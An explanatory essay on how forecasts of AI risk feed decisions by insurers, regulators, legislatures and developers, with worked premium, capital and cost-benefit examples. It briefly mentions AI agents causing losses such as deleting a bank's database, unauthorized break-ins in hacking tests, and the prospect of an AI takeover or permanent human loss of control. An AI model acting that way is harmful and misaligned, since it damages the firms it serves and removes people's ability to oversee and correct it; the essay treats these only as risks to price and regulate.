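To give a single probability of catastrophe by 2050, a forecaster has to estimate how likely each scenario is, which requires a milestone forecast. Suppose the chance of catastrophe by 2050 is 5% if progress is rapid and 1% otherwise. With a 20% chance of rapid progress, the overall chance of catastrophe is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1%, or 1.8%. With a 60% chance of rapid progress, it is 3.4%, so tripling the chance of rapid progress less than doubles the chance of catastrophe.

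The panel's cybercrime forecasts depend less on the pace of AI progress for 2026 than for 2031. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. For 2026, the median expert expects $25 billion with slow AI progress and $31 billion with rapid progress, a difference of 24%. For 2031, the figures are $46 billion and $70 billion, a difference of 52%. The FBI's total for 2026 will allow an early check on these forecasts, although it covers only reported losses.

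## Which decisions need a rate and which need a date

An insurer that sells one-year AI policies mainly needs a rate, because it has to estimate the claims it will pay next year. A legislature drafting a law that will take effect in two years mainly needs a date, because it has to have some idea of what AI will be able to do by then. Some other decisions can rely on test results.

| Decision | Who decides | Main input | Cost of an error |
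|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a one-year policy | Insurer | Rate and average size of losses | Underpriced policies or lost customers, until renewal |
| Capital to hold | Insurer and its regulator | 1-in-200-year loss | Insolvency, or money sitting idle |
| Limit on acceptable risk | Regulator | Rate of harm above a threshold | Approving dangerous systems or banning safe ones |
| When to add safeguards | AI developer | Test results | A poorly protected release or a needless delay |
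| When a law should take effect | Legislature | Date | Rules that come too late, or that fit the wrong technology |

### A small premium

A premium starts from the expected yearly loss, which is the rate of claims times the average payout. Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to process orders and wants a policy that pays $1 million if the agent causes a loss of at least that size. Among similar firms, such losses occur at a rate of 0.0125 per year. This firm has run its agent for two years without such a loss.

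Two years are too few to justify a rate of zero, but the insurer can give them some weight. Actuaries call this credibility weighting:

estimated rate = Z × firm's own rate + (1 − Z) × rate for similar firms

Z = years of record / (years of record + k)

The number k is larger when firms resemble one another, because one firm's record then adds less information. If k is 8, Z is 2/10, and the estimated rate is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.0125, or 0.01 per year. This is the same calculation as the earlier Bayesian update, with k in place of b. It works well for car insurance, where the rate for similar drivers comes from millions of policies, but for AI agents the rate for similar firms is little more than a guess.

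The expected loss is 0.01 × $1 million, or $10,000 per year. The insurer adds a loading of, say, 20% ($2,000) in case the estimated rate is too low.

It also needs capital for bad years. European Union rules require insurers to hold enough to survive a 1-in-200-year loss. If the insurer has 1,000 such policies and the losses are independent, it expects 10 claims a year, and the 1-in-200-year number is 19. It therefore needs $9 million beyond the expected claims, or $9,000 per policy. If investors want a 10% return on that money, each policy must earn another $900. Expenses and profit take 25% of the premium, so:

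premium = ($10,000 + $2,000 + $900) / (1 − 0.25) = $17,200

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula for AI agents, but its charge for bad years is proportional to the average of the worst 5% of outcomes.

If the true rate is 0.02, claims will average $20,000 per policy and the insurer will lose money. If it is 0.005, a competitor with better information can undercut the insurer and take its safest customers. The insurer can change the price at renewal in either case, so it needs next year's rate. The date of a new capability matters only if the capability could arrive before the policy ends.

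### Why accumulation defeats pooling

Selling more policies normally makes an insurer's losses more predictable. With 10,000 independent policies, the insurer expects 100 claims in an average year and about 127 in a 1-in-200 year, so the capital per policy falls from $9,000 to $2,700.

Now suppose that all the firms' agents run on the same AI model. Each firm has a 0.6% chance per year of a loss from its own mistakes. In one year out of 100, a faulty model update also causes losses at 40% of the firms. Each firm's total chance of a loss is still about 1%, so its expected loss is still about $10,000. But the 1-in-200-year loss now comes from the faulty update:

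| | 1-in-200-year loss | Capital per policy | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 policies, independent losses | $19 million | $9,000 | $17,200 |
| 10,000 policies, independent losses | $127 million | $2,700 | $16,400 |
| 1,000 policies, shared model | $404 million | $394,000 | $68,500 |
| 10,000 policies, shared model | $4.04 billion | $394,000 | $68,500 |

Few firms would pay $68,500 for a policy with an expected payout of $10,000. Xu and colleagues give a formula for the part of the risk that pooling cannot remove. If a shared failure happens in a fraction q of years, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches

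q × (1 − q) × (average loss in a shared-failure year − average loss in an ordinary year)²

In the example, q is 1% and the two averages are about $404,000 and $6,000. The standard deviation is the square root of the result, about $40,000 per policy. That is four times the expected loss, no matter how many policies the insurer sells.

The capital requirement also depends heavily on how often the shared failure happens. If faulty updates came once in 300 years instead of once in 100, they would be too rare to affect the 1-in-200-year loss, which would drop from $404 million to $14 million for the 1,000 policies. The insurer could meet the capital rule and still be unable to pay claims after a faulty update. Nobody has enough data to tell a 1-in-100-year model failure from a 1-in-300-year one.

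*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind over 80% of business deployments. Many applications can switch suppliers during an outage, which limits the damage, but switching helps less with a subtle error that nobody notices for weeks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers this dependence on a few models the only truly new obstacle to insuring AI, since insurers have dealt with versions of most other AI risks before.

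Losses can also accumulate within one firm. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated AI inspection system that approves a whole run of defective products, leading to thousands of identical claims.

Contracts have to define what counts as one event. Suppose a policy pays at most $10 million per event, and a faulty update costs a client $8 million at each of two hospitals. The insurer owes $16 million if these are two events but $10 million if they are one. After September 11, 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies should specify in advance which common causes, such as one bad dataset, make several losses a single event.

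### AI cover and exclusions in 2026

Most AI losses still fall under general policies that do not mention AI, which insurers call "silent" cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. An insurer that has never asked its customers about AI cannot charge for the risk or know how much of it depends on one supplier.

Many insurers are responding by excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms for most American business liability policies, introduced optional exclusions in January 2026. According to Lyons, one of them removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. Several large insurers have filed their own exclusions, and US regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO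 Says* that John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Doyle's concern is reasonable, because AI now plays some part in many ordinary business losses.

A smaller group of insurers sells explicit AI cover. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that insurers specialize, for example Munich Re in models whose performance declines over time and Coalition in deepfakes. Their comparison records what insurers say in public, which may differ from what they would pay on a claim. Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that the market still had no clear standard in September 2026.

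Insurance policies that explicitly cover AI pay at most about $50 million, and insurers often exclude failures of the underlying model. These limits and exclusions protect insurers from many claims at once by leaving the risk with their customers. Trout and colleagues believe that insurers could offer a single enterprise billions of dollars in cover by 2030 if they cooperate. This may be optimistic, since Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance. Even Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for AI catastrophes that cost over $50 billion.

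Governments could cover part of the losses from AI incidents that insurers don't, as the United States does for nuclear accidents. Insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry jointly pays about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for losses beyond that. To set such limits for AI, a legislature would need estimates of the largest losses, which are the least reliable part of any rate forecast.

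### Pricing from tests and usage records

Insurers usually start with low limits and expand as claims data arrive. Trout and colleagues doubt that this will work for AI agents, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months and old claims soon describe obsolete systems. They propose estimating the expected loss from three inputs:

expected loss = cost per failure × failures per use × number of uses

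The insurer takes the failure rate from tests under normal conditions and the number of uses from AI companies' logs. Tests in which experts try to make the system misbehave help the insurer estimate how much a failure could cost. The insurer then adjusts the result for the system's safeguards, the industry and the risk that losses accumulate.

Usage matters because it is changing fast. In an analysis by Trout's company, each year from 2023 to 2025 an index of AI incidents doubled while an index of usage grew 4.5-fold. Incidents per use therefore fell by about 80% in two years. The data are too noisy for a firm conclusion, but an insurer that set premiums by number of employees would miss both trends.

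Xu and colleagues go further and price each task from the agent's record of actions, so that deleting a bank's database costs more to insure than reading a file. In their simulated portfolio, this cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per task. Under a flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. The losses came from the researchers' own rules instead of real claims, so the results show how unfair a flat price could be but are little evidence of how accurate the method would be in practice.

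Basing insurance premiums on tests could also reduce the rate of incidents. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering inspections, which gives operators a reason to fix problems before an accident.

The least reliable step is estimating claims from test results. If the estimate were too low by a factor of 1.5, the median error in OpenAI's forecasts of its models' behavior, average claims in the premium example would be $15,000, leaving only $2,200 of the premium for capital, expenses and profit. And OpenAI was predicting unwanted answers, most of which would never lead to a claim.

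### Numerical limits on risk

Some regulators set the rate of harm they will accept. In aviation, the limit for each possible catastrophic failure is one per billion flight hours. Regulators started from the historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, about a tenth of which resulted from failures in the aircraft's systems. They therefore aimed for no more than one accident from system failures per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the target equally among them.

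Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of dying in an accident. For everyday decisions, the regulator uses a simpler benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. These goals guide its decisions, but a plant does not break the law merely because its estimated rate is higher.

Murray and colleagues favor limits on expected harm for AI too, because a model's abilities are only an indirect measure of the harm it does. A numerical limit would also let regulators compare AI with other dangers and let companies know how much safety is enough. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung were more cautious in a 2024 paper on risk thresholds. They recommended that companies use risk limits to help choose which capabilities should trigger safeguards, but base decisions mainly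 on the capabilities themselves.

The main objection is that nobody can check whether a system meets a very low limit. By the rule of three, showing that the rate of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year would take 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, or 300 years for a fleet of 100 reactors. If an AI regulator set a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year for incidents that kill at least 1,000 people, showing compliance would take 30,000 years without such an incident. Companies would have to use a model to show compliance instead, and they would have a strong incentive to choose favorable assumptions. Reactor suppliers, for example, predicted accident rates far below the observed rate.

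Aviation regulators accept a version of this objection. Nobody can tell how many errors remain in software after testing, so regulators require stricter development and checking for software whose failure would be more dangerous, rather than asking manufacturers to estimate the probability that it contains a dangerous error. AI models are more like software than like hydraulic pumps, so the billion-hour limit is a weaker precedent for AI than it first appears.

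Regulators could instead limit something that companies can measure. For example, showing that a model meets a limit of one unauthorized break-in per 100,000 test runs would require about 300,000 runs without a break-in. That is feasible for a company like Anthropic, whose first review of its hacking tests covered almost half that many. An inspector could verify compliance, although the limit would not directly measure deaths or financial losses.

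Some proposed laws specify the size of a harm without a rate. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let the US government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries. Evaluators who agreed that a model had a 2% chance per year of causing such harm could still disagree about whether the risk was "imminent". The journalist Shakeel Hashim argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the bill could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

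### Acting when a capability appears

AI developers' safety frameworks mostly avoid both kinds of forecast. A developer tests each model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer must add specified safeguards. The rule applies whether the model arrives in 2027 or 2035, and nobody has to estimate how many attacks it would cause.

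Without a rate, nobody knows how much the safeguards achieve. Murray and colleagues point out that a developer who has not measured the risk cannot show how much a safeguard reduces it or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Tests of single capabilities can also miss dangers that arise when several capabilities combine.

Developers still need to forecast dates if safeguards take time to build. Suppose better protection against model theft takes nine months to build, and the developer discovers the dangerous capability only by testing the finished model. The developer must either delay the release by nine months or start building the protection before the capability appears. Starting early requires a forecast of when the capability will appear, but only about nine months ahead.

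### The case for dates

Laws can take much longer. In late 2026, three members of the US House of Representatives released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks it among the strongest so far, but most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, most of it would start in July 2028, leaving 16 months of Christiano's three years. If Congress took another year to pass it, only four months would remain. A legislator who shares Christiano's view should therefore want a faster law, even if it is cruder.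 A legislator who expects dangerous systems around 2045 has time to wait for better evidence, and might reasonably fear that rules written now would be designed for the wrong technology.

Decisions about which safety research to fund also depend on when AI systems will arrive. A five-year project to understand how AI systems form goals will come too late if the systems it is meant for arrive in three years. A funder who expects them that soon should prefer work on current models.

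Some harms also leave no chance to learn from the first one. After a robotaxi kills a pedestrian, insurers can raise premiums, engineers can fix the software and regulators can suspend the service. If humans permanently lost control of AI, nobody could do any of these things. Forecasters can estimate a yearly rate for that danger beforehand, but they would have no record of past cases with which to correct it. Insurance would not help either, because no one could pay the claims.

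Finally, a new capability can make a good record useless. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, fixed 258 security flaws in all of 2025. With Anthropic's Mythos model, it fixed 423 in April 2026 alone. The flaws already existed, but few attackers could have found them. An insurer that estimated the rate of break-ins from the 2025 record would have measured how often attackers succeeded without such a model. To know how long that record would remain useful, the insurer needed to forecast when AI would become so much better at finding flaws.

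### Precautions that suit any date

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think people put far too much effort into refining dates. They argue that if the danger is already too high, the right policy is the same whether disaster is five years away or seven, and that a plan is too fragile if it has to change every time a company releases a new model.

They also object to treating the median date as a deadline. Suppose a project will have its greatest effect in 2029 and the median date for a dangerous capability is 2028. Someone who abandons the project for that reason ignores the 50% chance that the capability arrives later and anything the project would achieve before then.

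This argument is convincing for measures that are cheap, quick and useful in any case, such as incident reporting. Governments can also shorten some delays. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December 2026, a White House group called the SI Force gave developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

Dates matter more when money or political support is limited. They affect whether a donor should spend now or save, whether a student should begin a long degree, and which US administration is likely to make the most important decisions. They also affect the campaign for a pause. Critics worry that demanding one too early could make agreement harder later, when AI is improving fastest and a pause would matter most. Campaigners reply that early political victories tend to build influence instead of using it up.

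Both sides can be right because these decisions need only a rough date. They often depend on whether a milestone is three or twenty years away, but rarely on whether it is five or seven.

### Yes-or-no forecasts and the size of losses

In a 2020 paper on binary forecasts and real-world payoffs, Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, argues that being good at predicting whether an event will happen is different from being good at estimating how much harm it will do. The difference can be enormous when the harm has a heavy-tailed distribution.

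Suppose two forecasters agree that the chance of an AI loss above $1 billion next year is 2%. One thinks the tail has a shape parameter of 0.5, so the average loss above the threshold is $2 billion. The other thinks the shape is 0.9, which makes the average $10 billion. Their expected annual losses from such events are $40 million and $200 million, although they gave the same answer to the yes-or-no question.

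Taleb's point applies to milestone dates, since a forecast of "capability X by 2030" includes no estimate of how much damage X will do. It applies equally to the rate of incidents above a single threshold.

Philip Tetlock and colleagues, who study forecasting tournaments, replied that nobody has to choose between improving probability estimates and preparing for extreme events. Forecasters can also answer yes-or-no questions at several thresholds. Asking about a loss of more than $10 billion would reveal the disagreement between the two forecasters above, since the first would say 0.02% and the second about 0.15%, but it would not make either answer reliable.

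Some decisions depend only on a yes-or-no event. If a policy pays a fixed $1 billion whenever losses exceed that amount, its expected cost is $20 million per year under both forecasts. Insurers limit payouts partly to avoid having to estimate the tail, but a government that has to deal with the whole disaster has no such limit.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in a 2024 essay, arguing that estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster could base such an estimate on similar past events, a tested theory or personal judgment. They see no suitable past events and no adequate theory. That leaves judgment, and nobody can show skill at judging events this rare. They also argue that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that others can reasonably reject.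 They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

Their objection is strong against a law that depends on whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 5%. It is much weaker against rates for common incidents, such as driverless car crashes, for which there is data from millions of miles of driving. Governments also can't entirely avoid judging risk, because a regulator who rejects a costly safeguard is acting as though the risk were too low to justify it, even if nobody writes down a number.

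### A triage check and a virus detector

Suppose a group of hospitals uses AI to decide which patients need urgent care. It is considering a second check by nurses, which would cost $2 million a year and prevent half of the incidents in which a wrong decision kills at least one patient. The group values the harm from each incident at $20 million. The check is worthwhile if

0.5 × rate × $20 million > $2 million

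or if the rate is above 0.2 per year. At a rate of 0.3, the check prevents $3 million of harm per year and the hospitals should introduce it. At 0.1, it prevents only $1 million and they should not. A wrong choice in either case costs $1 million per year.

Three incidents in ten years would suggest a rate of 0.3 a year, but the 95% range would be about 0.06 to 0.9, so a larger record could easily change the decision. A forecast of when AI will match human doctors would not change it, because the hospitals can add or drop the check within a few months and so need only the current rate.

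Suppose a health agency is considering a system to detect engineered viruses in wastewater. The system takes two years to build and would be useful only once AI can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. If the agency starts at the beginning of 2027, the system will be ready at the beginning of 2029. Waiting a year would save $50 million but leave the country without the system during 2029. The agency estimates that after the capability arrives, each year without the system adds $1 billion in expected losses.

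If the capability arrives before 2029, waiting exposes the country for a full extra year. If it arrives during 2029, the average extra exposure is half a year. Two forecasts of the date lead to opposite decisions:

| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the capability arrives before 2029 | 20% | 1% |
| Chance that it arrives during 2029 | 15% | 1% |
| Expected loss from waiting | $275 million | $15 million |
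| Better choice | Start now | Wait a year |

The agency cannot use the record of past attacks to choose, because in this example amateurs have carried out no AI-guided virus attacks, and both forecasts imply none so far. The $1 billion figure is also uncertain, but halving it would not change either decision.

The agency should start now if the chance of arrival before 2029, plus half the chance of arrival during 2029, is above 5%. Most forecasts with a median in the early 2030s would probably meet that condition, so the agency could act without settling whether 2031 or 2033 is the better guess.
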